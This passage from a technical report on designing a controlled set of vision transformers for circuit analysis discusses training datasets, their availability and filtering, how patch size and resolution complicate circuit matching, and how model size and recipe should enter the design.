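COCO comes close to suiting every objective, because its photographs have both object labels and captions. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* used these labels to train a supervised model on COCO alongside SimCLR and CLIP. The supervised model did best on COCO, with 90.6% against 89.0% for SimCLR and 88.4% for CLIP, but it averaged only 47.2% on other datasets, well behind both. COCO is also small, with 120,000 images, less than a tenth as many as ImageNet has, and larger collections usually have either labels or captions but not both.

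### The closed datasets behind well-known models

Many of the best-known ViTs were trained on unreleased datasets. In the table below, "alt-text" means the description a web page provides for readers who can't see an image.

| Dataset | Owner | Images | Supervision | Models that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M | Google | 300 million | 375 million automatic labels, 18,291 classes | the largest original ViTs |
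| JFT-3B | Google | nearly 3 billion | semi-automatic labels, about 30,000 classes | ViT-G |
| WebLI | Google | 10 billion | 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages | SigLIP, PaliGemma |
| WIT | OpenAI | 400 million | text from the web | CLIP |
| LVD-142M | Meta | 142 million | none | DINOv2 |
| LVD-1689M | Meta | 1.7 billion | none | DINOv3 |

Google's software labeled the images in the proprietary JFT-300M dataset using a mixture of web signals, and about 20% of the labels are noisy, according to *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes the larger JFT-3B as proprietary too.

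Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced WebLI in *PaLI*. According to its datasheet, Google won't distribute the dataset to third parties. Google also plans to "refresh" it to follow data policies, so even its own researchers may eventually be unable to train on the original version. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes WebLI as instrumental to SigLIP and PaliGemma and introduces a version ten times as large.

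OpenAI built CLIP's dataset by searching the web for images whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term. The terms included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database that also supplies ImageNet's classes, so ImageNet's class names helped to select CLIP's images.

ImageNet influenced Meta's datasets even more directly. To train *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with 1.2 billion web images and kept those that most resembled images in curated collections, including ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k). They typically kept four nearest neighbours for each curated image. DINOv2's loss doesn't use labels, but ImageNet's categories still influenced which images the model was trained on.

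For LVD-1689M, Meta's researchers sorted 17 billion public Instagram images into clusters with DINOv2 and sampled evenly from them. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the data. After a shortened training run, accuracy on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, was 70.1% with raw Instagram images and 87.0% with the final mixture, which also contained ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose much less, from 84.8% to 87.2%. Someone comparing DINOv3 with another model could easily attribute its ability to tell species apart to the objective, when that ability came mostly from the choice of images.

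### What researchers cannot do without the data

Researchers outside Google can find a circuit in SigLIP using its public weights. But without WebLI, its training data, they can't train DINO on the same images or retrain SigLIP with another seed to find out where the circuit came from. They also can't train on chosen subsets, as Fan and colleagues did when they trained DINOv2 only on images that contained text.

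Outsiders also can't check JFT-3B or WebLI for overlap with test images. Google removed 927,000 near-duplicates of its evaluation images from JFT-3B and compared WebLI with 68 common datasets. Those checks don't cover new photographs that a researcher collects from the web to study cat circuits, and SigLIP may have trained on some of them.

Individual features are also harder to interpret without the training images. Researchers usually choose a feature's name by looking at the images that activate it most, and they use a substitute such as ImageNet when they don't have the originals. A SigLIP feature for receipts might then look useless, or get a misleading name from ImageNet photographs that activate it weakly.

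### A comparison that only Google can repeat in full

*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared captioning with CLIP's objective on one billion English image-text pairs from WebLI. Both kinds of model trained on up to nine billion pairs, counting repeats, with the same type of ViT and almost the same compute. Batch size still differed, at about 8,000 for CapPa, the main captioning model, and 16,000 for the main CLIP model.

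The researchers also tested OpenAI's CLIP, which shows how a comparison with a public checkpoint would have turned out. All models in this table are base-size ViTs with 16-pixel patches.

| Accuracy (%) | CapPa | Retrained CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP | CapPa minus retrained CLIP | CapPa minus OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images (OCR-VQA) | 62.2 | 56.5 | 60.0 | +5.7 | +2.2 |
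| Questions about scenes (GQA) | 55.7 | 54.8 | 57.5 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Car models, from ten examples each | 86.6 | 82.9 | 70.2 | +3.7 | +16.4 |

Using OpenAI's CLIP checkpoint instead of the matched model would have made CapPa's advantage look less than half as large in reading and four times as large on cars. CLIP would also have scored higher on questions about scenes, although the matched models differ only slightly there.

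The reading result makes CapPa and the retrained CLIP an attractive pair for circuit analysis. Google published the training code, but others can't train a second pair on the same data to check whether a difference between their circuits is due to the seed.

Tschannen and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on LAION-400M, a public dataset. CapPa again matched CLIP at classification from a few examples, but they didn't test reading. Six months later, LAION took that dataset down as well, 404 Media reported.

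### Open datasets and their problems

| Dataset | Images | Labels | Text | What others can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | human | none | images, for non-commercial research |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | human | none | images, for non-commercial research |
| ImageNet-Captions | less than half of ImageNet-1k | human | original Flickr text | text to add to ImageNet |
| CC12M | 12 million | none | filtered alt-text | links and text |
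| YFCC15M | 15 million | none | Flickr titles and descriptions | Creative Commons images, some now missing |
| CommonPool (DataComp) | 12.8 billion | none | alt-text | links, text and hashes |
| Re-LAION-5B | 5.5 billion | none | alt-text | links and text, on request |
| MetaCLIP | 2 billion in Fan and colleagues' study | none | alt-text | a method for selecting images |

None of these datasets has both labels and captions for more than a million images. ImageNet-Captions has them, but it is small, and its captions are whatever the photographers wrote.

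MetaCLIP is hard to use as a fixed factor level. It selects images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and balances them with a list based on CLIP's original search terms (*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025)). Two groups that apply the method to different crawls will get different images.

Most of the web datasets are indexes of links, and their licences cover the index but not the photographs. For example, CommonPool's index is licensed under CC-BY-4.0 and Re-LAION's under Apache 2.0. YFCC is an exception because its photographers chose Creative Commons licences, which generally allow others to share copies.

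Links also stop working. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tried to download about 40 billion images for CommonPool and obtained 16.8 billion, or 42%. YFCC is still relatively easy to obtain, but *e-means* (2026) notes that individual images keep disappearing. Missing images could confound a zoo's comparisons. If its makers downloaded a dataset for the CLIP models and again two years later for the DINO models, both the objective and the data would have changed.

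An entire dataset can become unavailable, as LAION-5B did. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 links in it to known or likely child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. LAION (2024) then compared the dataset with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. The lists contained hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change when the file changes, so nobody at LAION had to open the images.

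The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 in two versions. The research version omits 1.1% of the original links, and the safer version omits 3.0%, including most of the sexually explicit images. Anyone who retrains an old LAION model should use one of these, even though the data will differ slightly from the original.

LAION concluded that automatic filters alone can't guarantee that a dataset contains no illegal images. Gadre and colleagues relied on similar filters for CommonPool, so anyone building a zoo should have CommonPool's links and hashes checked against the same kind of list before downloading anything.

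Another problem is that trained models helped to select many of these images. LAION-400M kept image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as a good match, and DataComp-1B, the best-known subset of CommonPool, also relied partly on CLIP scores. *SigLino* (2025) used DINOv3 to select the 200 million images in OpenLVD200M, an open counterpart to Meta's datasets. A dataset filtered by CLIP might favour CLIP in a comparison with DINO, since it contains images that CLIP could already match to their text.

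The choice of training data can make a big difference to accuracy. Gadre and colleagues report the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of CLIP models with the same architecture and compute: 73.1% after training on LAION-2B, 75.5% on OpenAI's data and 79.2% on DataComp-1B.

### Filling in the missing labels and captions

ImageNet lacks captions and the web datasets lack labels, so a zoo's makers would have to add them.

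A captioning model could describe every ImageNet photograph. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* made CLIP much better by using BLIP's captions for Flickr images, so this would probably work. However, BLIP's captions would partly determine what CLIP learns to represent. If they mention brand names but ignore graffiti, training would encourage CLIP to represent brand names much more than graffiti. The captioner may also contain a CLIP encoder, in which case the new CLIP model would inherit some of the old one's biases.

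Turning the labels into captions avoids this. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* tested this on COCO. CLIP averaged 59.2% accuracy on other datasets when trained on captions that named every labelled object in consistent words, compared with 57.5% when trained on one human caption per image. ImageNet has only one label per image, though, so CLIP's task would become almost the same as supervised classification. A batch of 4,096 images from 1,000 classes would also contain about four images of each class with identical captions, and for each image, CLIP's loss would treat three of those four captions as wrong.

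A classifier trained on ImageNet could label web images. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) labeled images from JFT and YFCC this way, then trained further classifiers on the new labels. Accuracy with the public YFCC images was within 0.3 points of accuracy with the private JFT images for six of the seven network sizes tested on both.

These labels would pass on the classifier's mistakes. A classifier that uses graffiti to recognise freight cars may label a painted wall "freight car", and the next model would learn that label as correct. Many web images, such as charts, don't belong to any ImageNet class, and discarding them would change the training set for every objective. Noisy Student kept only 34 million of YFCC's 100 million images before rebalancing the classes.

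The words in a caption can also serve as labels, as in SuperClass. Radford and colleagues describe an early version from 2016, in which a network that predicted words from YFCC's titles, descriptions and hashtags transferred to other tasks about as well as one trained on ImageNet. This method doesn't need another model to produce the labels, so they carry no information from one unless a model wrote the captions. But it would turn the zoo's supervised models into SuperClass models, which learn from the same text as CLIP, with the same omissions and ambiguous words such as "crane".

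The makers should label both data sources with the same method. If the supervised models had human labels on ImageNet and machine labels on web images, a difference between them could come from either the images or the labels. A difference caused by the labels would look like an interaction between objective and data, because DINO and MAE don't use labels.

### Two data levels of ten million images

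The data factor could have two levels, 10 million images from ImageNet-21k and 10 million from CommonPool. The source of the images can then vary without changing their quantity. If every model trains on 400 million images, counting repeats, each image appears 40 times at both levels. Comparing ImageNet-1k with a two-billion-image web dataset would change the source, the quantity and the number of repeats together.

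Ten million images should be enough for CLIP, since Liu and colleagues trained a usable CLIP model on a DataComp subset of that size. ImageNet-1k would be easier to obtain and label, but showing the model 400 million images during training would take about 312 passes through it.

The web level should be a random sample from CommonPool after removing unsafe images, near-duplicates and unusable captions. The makers shouldn't filter by CLIP score, even though filtering would probably make the models more accurate. Tschannen and colleagues also selected their billion pairs without comparing images with text.

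About four million ImageNet-21k images would be left over. The makers could train a classifier on these and use it to label both levels, so it never labels an image from its own training set. It would probably still be more accurate on ImageNet photographs than on web images, so people should check a sample from each level. A single captioning model could write several captions for every image, without access to the labels.

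The supervised and CLIP models would then both learn from machine-made text, which is a drawback because most of the models people want to understand didn't. Training six more models could show how much this matters: three supervised models on ImageNet's human labels and three CLIP models on the web images' original alt-text. If CLIP's reading circuit were strong with alt-text and weak with machine captions, the captions would be a more likely cause of the weakness than CLIP's loss.

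The zoo's makers should take the images for finding circuits equally from both sources, and remove those images and their near-duplicates from the training data. Using only ImageNet photographs would test half of the zoo's models on familiar kinds of images and the other half on unfamiliar ones.

Before training starts, the makers should download all the data once and freeze a list that records each image's link, a hash of its original file, its label, its captions and its data level. Every model would train from the same stored copy. At WebLI's average of about 27 kilobytes per image, both levels together would need about 540 gigabytes, so storage isn't a serious obstacle.

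The makers may not be allowed to publish their copy of the CommonPool images. Others could download the images that are still online and check them against the hashes, but they couldn't replace the missing ones. If sharing the images matters more than resembling CLIP's original data, YFCC is the better choice for the second level. But its photographs are less typical of the web, and the two levels would differ less because many ImageNet photographs also come from Flickr.

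The makers may still have to remove images from a frozen list, for example when someone finds illegal or private ones, so they should number each version and record which one each model was trained on. LAION removed 2,236 links from its dataset, and the same rate would remove about four images out of 10 million, too few to justify retraining. Filtering as broadly as LAION's research version would remove about 112,000, so the makers should do any broad filtering before they train the first model.

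## How do patch size and input resolution get in the way of matching circuits?

Even when every model trains on the same stored images, two models with different patch sizes cut those images into different numbers of tokens. For a square image with sides of H pixels and patches with sides of p pixels, the number of patch tokens is

N = (H / p)²

Dividing a 224×224-pixel image into square patches 32, 16, 14 or 8 pixels wide gives 49, 196, 256 or 784 tokens. The CLS token adds one more, and some models also add register tokens, which don't represent any patch. Comparing cat circuits in models with 32-pixel and 8-pixel patches therefore means comparing a graph over 50 positions with one over 785.

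### What a different grid does to a circuit

Suppose a cat's eye is 20 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can contain the whole eye, so the first MLP can respond to it. With 8-pixel patches, the eye covers at least nine tokens. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) points out that information from outside a patch can reach a token only through attention. A model with 8-pixel patches therefore needs attention to combine information from these tokens before an MLP can detect the eye. A CLT reflects attention only indirectly, so it would miss more of this model's eye circuit.

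Attention patterns also have different shapes. A head that always attends to the patch on its left moves information 32 pixels in a model with 32-pixel patches and 8 pixels in a model with 8-pixel patches. Attention weights can't be compared directly between models with different numbers of tokens either, because each token's weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.05 is 2.5 times the average in a model with 50 tokens and almost ten times the average in a model with 197.

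Position embeddings don't correspond between grids of different sizes either. The 20th patch is near the right edge of a 7×7 grid but in the upper left of a 14×14 grid. This may matter little for some circuits, since Nguyen and colleagues found that removing position embeddings from a ViT-Base lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.2%.

The total number of feature activations per image depends on the number of tokens. Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs for a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches have more than 500 active features per patch, or at least 24,500 activations per image. With the same number per patch, a model with 16-pixel patches would have at least 98,000. But a patch with a quarter of the area might need only a quarter as many features, which would leave the total unchanged. Joseph and colleagues suggest that large patches may help explain why vision SAEs have so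 many more active features than language SAEs, and they call for further investigation.

None of the studies discussed here compares SAE features or circuits between patch sizes. Chen and colleagues trained CLTs on CLIP models with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches but don't report how the two differed. Comparing these CLTs would be a first step that takes few resources.

### Patch size, resolution and grid

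Patch size, resolution and token count are tied together, so an experimenter can hold only one of them fixed while changing the other two.

| What stays fixed | Example | Grid | Detail in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 224-pixel images with patches of 32, 16 and 8 | 7×7, 14×14, 28×28 | same |
| Patch size | 16-pixel patches with images of 112, 224 and 448 | 7×7, 14×14, 28×28 | increases |
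| Token count | patches of 14, 16 and 32 with images of 196, 224 and 448 | 14×14 | increases |

The equal-grid design in the last row makes circuits easiest to align. In all three models, token 20 covers the same part of the scene, and the attention patterns have the same shape. The models still differ in how much detail each token receives. A patch holds 588 colour values at 196 pixels, 768 at 224 and 3,072 at 448, and ViT-Base turns each patch into a token with 768 values. The first layer could in principle preserve every colour value at 224 pixels, but at 448 it has to compress them fourfold, which loses some of the sharper image's detail.

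The extra detail exists only if the original photographs are large enough. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Laws in Patchification* that ImageNet images average about 490×430 pixels. When they enlarged images and patches together beyond this size, accuracy stopped improving and eventually fell. They attribute the fall to unstable training caused by the growing number of weights in the first layer.

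Nguyen and colleagues kept a 14×14 grid while shrinking the images from 224 pixels to 14. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed at first, then fell steeply. Circuits for reading small printed words might degrade before accuracy falls, because ImageNet labels rarely depend on reading.

Changing the resolution while keeping the patch size fixed is the least informative design because it changes both the grid and the level of detail. Researchers use this design when they compare CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels with DINOv2 at 518. An object appears more than twice as large in DINOv2's input, so a 14-pixel patch covers a smaller part of it.

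When patch size varies at a fixed resolution, only the image's division into tokens changes. This is the most useful meaning of "patch size" for a zoo.

Letting patches overlap also changes the token count without changing the resolution or patch size. *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) used 32-pixel patches with a stride of 30 pixels to get an 8×8 grid and 9 pixels to get a 24×24 grid, after adjusting the image size by one or two pixels. This was only slightly less accurate than changing the patch size. But it wouldn't suit MAE, because the network could copy many of the missing pixels from overlapping patches that were still visible.

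### Do smaller patches help because there are more tokens?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens separately from patch size. They trained a supervised ViT-Base on 128-pixel images with 16-pixel patches, then lengthened the sequence by interpolating between its tokens, which added no new information. For comparison, they trained models with smaller patches.

| Number of tokens | ImageNet accuracy with interpolated tokens (%) | ImageNet accuracy with smaller patches (%) |
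|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 256 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| 1,024 | 78.2 | 82.3 |

More tokens alone made almost no difference. The paper concludes that smaller patches help by recovering information that large patches compress. However, a 16×16-pixel patch has 768 colour values and a ViT-Base token has 768 dimensions, so the first layer needn't have lost anything. The details may still be in the token but be harder for later layers to use. These two explanations predict different circuits. If the first layer discards details such as whiskers, a model with large patches will have no whisker feature. If it keeps them, the model may have that feature, along with more active features per token.

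The paper's most extreme experiment treated every pixel of a 224×224 image as a token, giving 50,176 tokens. Accuracy rose to 84.6%, from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches. That network was an Adventurer, which uses a Mamba layer instead of attention, so the result is weak evidence about attention circuits. Still, the effect of patch size seems to depend on model size. Going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches improved accuracy by 2.7 points in the smallest Adventurer and 1.3 points in the base-sized one.

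The effect may also depend on the training objective. Nguyen and colleagues trained small ViTs with patches 1 or 2 pixels wide on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide. They trained some models only on labels, and trained others as MAEs before training them on labels.

| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | 2-pixel patches | 1-pixel patches | Effect of smaller patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, labels only | 83.6 | 85.1 | +1.5 |
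| ViT-Tiny, MAE then labels | 85.7 | 86.0 | +0.3 |
| ViT-Small, labels only | 83.7 | 86.4 | +2.7 |
| ViT-Small, MAE then labels | 87.4 | 87.7 | +0.3 |

Smaller patches helped much less after MAE training, at both model sizes. The evidence is thin, since the paper doesn't report repeated seeds, the MAE models had extra training, and the images were much smaller than a zoo would use. But an interaction between patch size and objective would be unsurprising, because patch size changes MAE's task. Masking 75% of the patches in a 224-pixel image leaves about 12 visible patches if each is 32 pixels wide, or 196 if each is 8 pixels wide. The total visible area is nearly the same, but with small patches a missing pixel usually has a visible one nearby, so the model can rely more on local patterns.

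Patch size affects DINO through its 96-pixel crops, which contain only 9 patches at a patch size of 32 pixels, compared with 144 at 8 pixels. The crops also don't divide evenly into 14-pixel patches. The supervised and CLIP losses don't involve patches directly, so patch size changes the backbone but not the training task.

### One network that accepts many patch sizes

A FlexiViT uses one set of weights for every patch size. At each training step, Beyer and colleagues randomly chose one of ten patch sizes between 8 and 48 pixels. Their images were 240 pixels wide, so the number of tokens ranged from 25 to 900. Only the patch embedding and the position embeddings depend on the patch size. The network stores one copy of each and resizes them as needed.

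Simply stretching the patch-embedding weights would make the tokens too large. Suppose a patch is a single pixel with value 3 and weight 2, so the token is 3 × 2 = 6. Doubling the patch's width and height gives four pixels with value 3, and if each has weight 2, the token becomes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

The solution is to choose weights that undo the effect of resizing. Let x be the pixel values of a patch, ω the original weights for one dimension of the token, and B the matrix that resizes the patch. The new weights ω̂ should satisfy

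(Bx) · ω̂ = x · ω

Beyer and colleagues use

ω̂ = (Bᵀ)⁺ ω

where ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. In the example, this gives each pixel a weight of 0.5, and 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6. When the patch gets larger, the two sides match exactly. When it gets smaller, some detail disappears and the match is usually approximate.

This formula also shows that the number of pixels in a patch matters little by itself. Beyer and colleagues took a trained ViT with 8-pixel patches, enlarged its patches and the images together, and adjusted the weights in this way. Accuracy stayed nearly constant. The important factors are how much of the scene each token covers and how much detail the image contains.

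The FlexiViT paper used CKA to compare the model's activations across patch sizes. The patch tokens were similar across grid sizes up to the MLP in block 6, diverged there, and became similar again in the last block. The CLS token stayed similar throughout. In block 6, a token in the centre of the image was most similar to the tokens at the same location on the other grids, so tokens still corresponded by location even though the overall representations had diverged.

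The network's behaviour did change with patch size. With 48-pixel and 40-pixel patches, it predicted the same ImageNet-21k class for only 67.4% of images. When an image's shape suggested one class and its texture another, larger patches made the network rely less on texture, mainly because it became worse at recognising textures. Separately trained ViTs with 16-pixel and 30-pixel patches showed about the same balance between shape and texture as the FlexiViT did at those sizes. Two models with the same training objective could therefore rely on fur to different degrees because their patch sizes differ.

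A FlexiViT is a useful control because changing its patch size doesn't change its weights, seed or training data. But it can't replace separately trained models, because its weights have to work for every patch size, which may force it to use similar circuits across sizes. Ordinary ViTs lose accuracy quickly when researchers change their patch size after training, so their weights are probably more specialised to one patch size.

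The FlexiViT in the CKA analysis also started from the weights of a ViT with 8-pixel patches and was trained to match that model's predictions at every patch size, which is another reason for its representations to be similar across sizes. Beyer and colleagues also trained an image-text version from scratch, but they didn't analyse its representations or try DINO or MAE.

For a zoo, a FlexiViT would be most useful for testing methods of comparing circuits. Researchers could extract its cat circuit with 16-pixel patches and again with 8-pixel patches, where each large patch covers exactly four small ones. If the two circuits barely overlapped, researchers could infer little about the effects of training from a similarly low overlap between two separately trained models with those patch sizes.

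### Four ways to align circuits, and what they lose

One option is to pool tokens onto a common grid. Averaging each 2×2 block of a 14×14 grid gives a 7×7 grid, which matches the grid of a model with 32-pixel patches. Averaging SAE feature activations is better than averaging the raw tokens, because the SAE was trained on individual tokens and may not work on averages.

Pooling discards differences within each block. A feature with activation 8 in one token and 0 in the other three has the same average as a feature with activation 2 in all four. Pooling also hides any attention between the four tokens, which may be how a model with smaller patches combines the parts of an eye. Patches of 14 pixels make pooling much less practical. At 224 pixels they give a 16×16 grid, while patches of 16 pixels give a 14×14 grid, and the finest grid that divides both evenly is 2×2.

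Another option is to ignore location. To simplify the circuit for a single image, Chen and colleagues add up the weights of the connections between two features over all token positions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* averages each feature over the patches instead. Neither choice makes every feature comparable across grids. Suppose a fur feature has activation 1 wherever there is fur, and an eye feature has activation 1 in a single token:

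| | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fur, active in 20 or 80 tokens: sum | 20 | 80 |
| Fur: average over all patches | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Eye, active in 1 token: sum | 1 | 1 |
| Eye: average over all patches | 0.020 | 0.005 |

Summing over positions exaggerates the fur feature in the model with smaller patches, and averaging makes that model's eye feature look less important. Summing can also change which connections remain after pruning. A connection between two patch features counts once for every position where it occurs, while a connection to CLS always ends at a single token. Smaller patches may therefore strengthen connections between patch features relative to connections to CLS. Both summing and averaging also discard the spatial arrangement of the features.

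Researchers could instead match features that are active in the same region of the image, but they would first need to make the finer map coarser. Otherwise, if one feature marks a 16-pixel eye exactly and its counterpart marks the 32-pixel patch around it, their intersection over union is only 0.25, even though both detect the eye.

A more serious problem is that a feature may be active on one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "despair" feature in CLIP that was most active on a patch of floor. Tracing the activation back to the input showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. In a manual check of 100 features per layer, such mismatches were rare before layer 9 but affected about 14% of features in layer 22.

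Matching features by the pixels that activate them would avoid this problem. In tests that inserted patches into a blank image, patches chosen by tracing a feature's activation back to the pixels restored that activation better than the patches where the feature was most active. However, tracing requires a backward pass through the network for each feature, and it doesn't show which property of the region matters.

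Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of features that were active in nearly the same places but represented different properties. They distinguished the features in each pair by changing one feature at a time and decoding the result back into an image. A zoo would need a decoder for each model to do this, and the benefit may be small. When a language model had to predict which of two bird photographs would activate a DINOv3 feature more, adding the decoded images to its examples raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8%, but accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet.

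The simplest option is to compare only CLS token features, since every model has exactly one CLS token. This discards the patch tokens, where most object-part features probably form. In FlexiViT, the CLS token stayed similar across patch sizes even where the patch tokens diverged, so a CLS-only comparison could miss a real difference. It would also be unfair to MAE, whose loss acts on the patch tokens.

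Gu and colleagues connect CLS features to the patch features that influence them, which would recover some of the missing circuit. But they rank the patch features by summing each one's influence across patches, which brings back the problem of unequal token counts.

### A main patch size and a small crossed subset

Researchers can avoid most of these repairs by comparing objectives only between models with the same patch size. They would measure the overlap between CLIP's and DINO's cat circuits with 16-pixel patches, measure it again with 32-pixel patches, and compare the two results, without having to match tokens across grids. They should also measure the overlap between seeds at each patch size, because the dictionaries may fit one size better than the other.

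The main patch size should be 16 pixels, with 224-pixel images. Most checkpoints that people already compare use 16-pixel patches, and 224 pixels is a common resolution for them.

A second patch size of 32 pixels seems best. Each 32-pixel patch contains exactly four 16-pixel patches, which helps if researchers want to align the grids, and several of the existing circuit studies used CLIP models with 32-pixel patches. The main drawback is lower accuracy. Beyer and colleagues cite ImageNet accuracies of 79.1% for a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches and 85.6% with 8-pixel patches. But Wang and colleagues estimate that models with 8-pixel patches take about five times as long to train as those with 16-pixel patches. A second size of 14 pixels would be closer to DINOv2 but too similar to 16 to reveal much.

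Only a few combinations need the second patch size. The makers could train all four objectives with 32-pixel patches on the web images, keeping the backbone size and recipe fixed. Small printed words are probably more common in these images than in ImageNet, so an effect of patch size on reading circuits should be easier to detect. With three seeds each, these four combinations add 12 models. The full design has 64 combinations, 32 of them with the second patch size, so keeping only these four of the 32 reduces the total to 36.

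The subset would show whether differences between objectives depend on patch size in one setting, but not whether they do for models trained on ImageNet or for larger backbones. If CLIP and DINO differed much more at one patch size than at the other, the makers should train the missing combinations before drawing conclusions about objectives in general.

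## How should model size and training recipe enter the design?

Vision transformers come in a few standard sizes. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, give the dimensions of three common ones:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Width (values per token) | 384 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| Parameters | 22 million | 86 million | 307 million |

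The width divided by the number of heads is 64 in every column, so larger models have more heads of the same size. Going from S to B doubles the width and the number of heads but leaves the depth at 12 layers. Going from B to L increases all three.

### Why ViT-S and ViT-B are easier to match

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a circuit can have. Layer 5 has four layers before it in both ViT-S and ViT-B, so a feature there could result from equally many steps in either model. The tools for finding circuits also stay the same between these two models. A CLT has one decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which makes 78 matrices for the 12 layers of ViT-S or ViT-B and 300 for the 24 layers of ViT-L. If ViT-L seemed to have more long-range connections than ViT-B, part of the reason might be that its CLT has more decoder matrices between distant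 layers.

Even when two models have the same number of layers, the same layer number doesn't guarantee the same stage of processing. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured how similar an image's tokens are to each other in pretrained ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L models. The similarity drops when the network adds position embeddings, stays near zero, and rises again in the last few layers. It stayed near zero for 6 layers in ViT-S, 12 in ViT-B and 14 in ViT-L. These lengths depend on the threshold for "near zero", but they are a reason to check whether the layers of ViT-S and ViT-B match instead of assuming it.

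Researchers can match ViT-L to ViT-B by relative depth, which pairs layer 16 of 24 with layer 8 of 12 and corrects much of the mismatch. In Krishna Kumar's ViT-B, the tokens had lost most of their detail about the original patches and gained information about the class by around layer 8. ViT-L reached a similar point at around layer 18, fairly close to the 16 that relative depth predicts. Comparing layer 8 in both models would have been much worse, because a linear probe on the CLS token at that layer scored 60.4% in ViT-B and 28.9% in ViT-L.

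But relative depth doesn't show how ViT-L uses its extra layers. Suppose ViT-B builds a curve detector in its first three layers. ViT-L might also build one in three layers, or spread the work over six. A connection between neighbouring layers in ViT-B could therefore correspond to a longer path in ViT-L, and rescaling the layer numbers wouldn't show whether it does.

Relative depth works well for matching layers across model sizes for at least one simple property. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed public models striped patterns at 36 angles and scored each layer on whether patterns with similar angles had similar representations. When they plotted the scores against relative depth, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided in OpenCLIP, DINOv2, DeiT III and MAE. The curves changed with size only in AIMv2, a family trained to predict each piece of its input from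 the preceding pieces. All AIMv2 sizes have 24 layers and differ in width, so they conclude that width changes what a layer encodes and depth doesn't.

Their other results count against this conclusion, because the S and B versions of DINOv2 and DeiT III also differ only in width and number of heads, yet their curves coincide. That is encouraging for a zoo with ViT-S and ViT-B. However, the researchers sampled only nine depths per model, so they could have missed a shift of a layer or two in the larger models. Oquab and colleagues also distilled the smaller public DINOv2 models from the largest one, which may have made them unusually similar.

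The zoo should therefore use ViT-S and ViT-B as its two levels of scale. Researchers who also want to study depth could train a custom 24-layer model with the width of ViT-S and about 43 million parameters. This model would differ from ViT-S only in depth, whereas ViT-L also differs in width and number of attention heads.

### Do circuits persist as models grow?

The best evidence comes from language models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traces circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were in the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna".

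Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters did this in much the same way. Some heads detected the repeated name, others steered attention away from it, and a third group copied the remaining name. The circuits differed in small ways; for example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repetition.

Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and the number of components ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. The larger circuits don't necessarily use a more complicated method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia circuits of different sizes can do the same job, and larger models also have more components to draw on. ViT-S has 84 heads and MLPs and ViT-B has 156, so a circuit with a fifth of them would have about 17 components in ViT-S and 31 in ViT-B. A zoo's makers should therefore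 report the share of the model's components in each circuit as well as the number.

Tigges and colleagues note that they studied only one model family, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied methods. A network can probably recognise a cat in more ways than it can copy a name.

None of the vision studies discussed here traces the same circuit in ViTs of several sizes trained with one recipe. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models and found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of parameters and how universal a model's representations were. But two models can represent the same things and compute them differently, so size could still affect circuits. Model size should remain a factor in the zoo, especially because Fan and colleagues found that the gap between CLIP and DINOv2 changed with size.

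### The effect of size depends on the recipe

Steiner and colleagues ran one of the most systematic studies of ViT recipes so far. They trained supervised models of several sizes with 28 recipes, combining seven augmentation strengths, two weight decay values, and regularisation on or off. The name AugReg, short for augmentation and regularisation, now also refers to the models they released.

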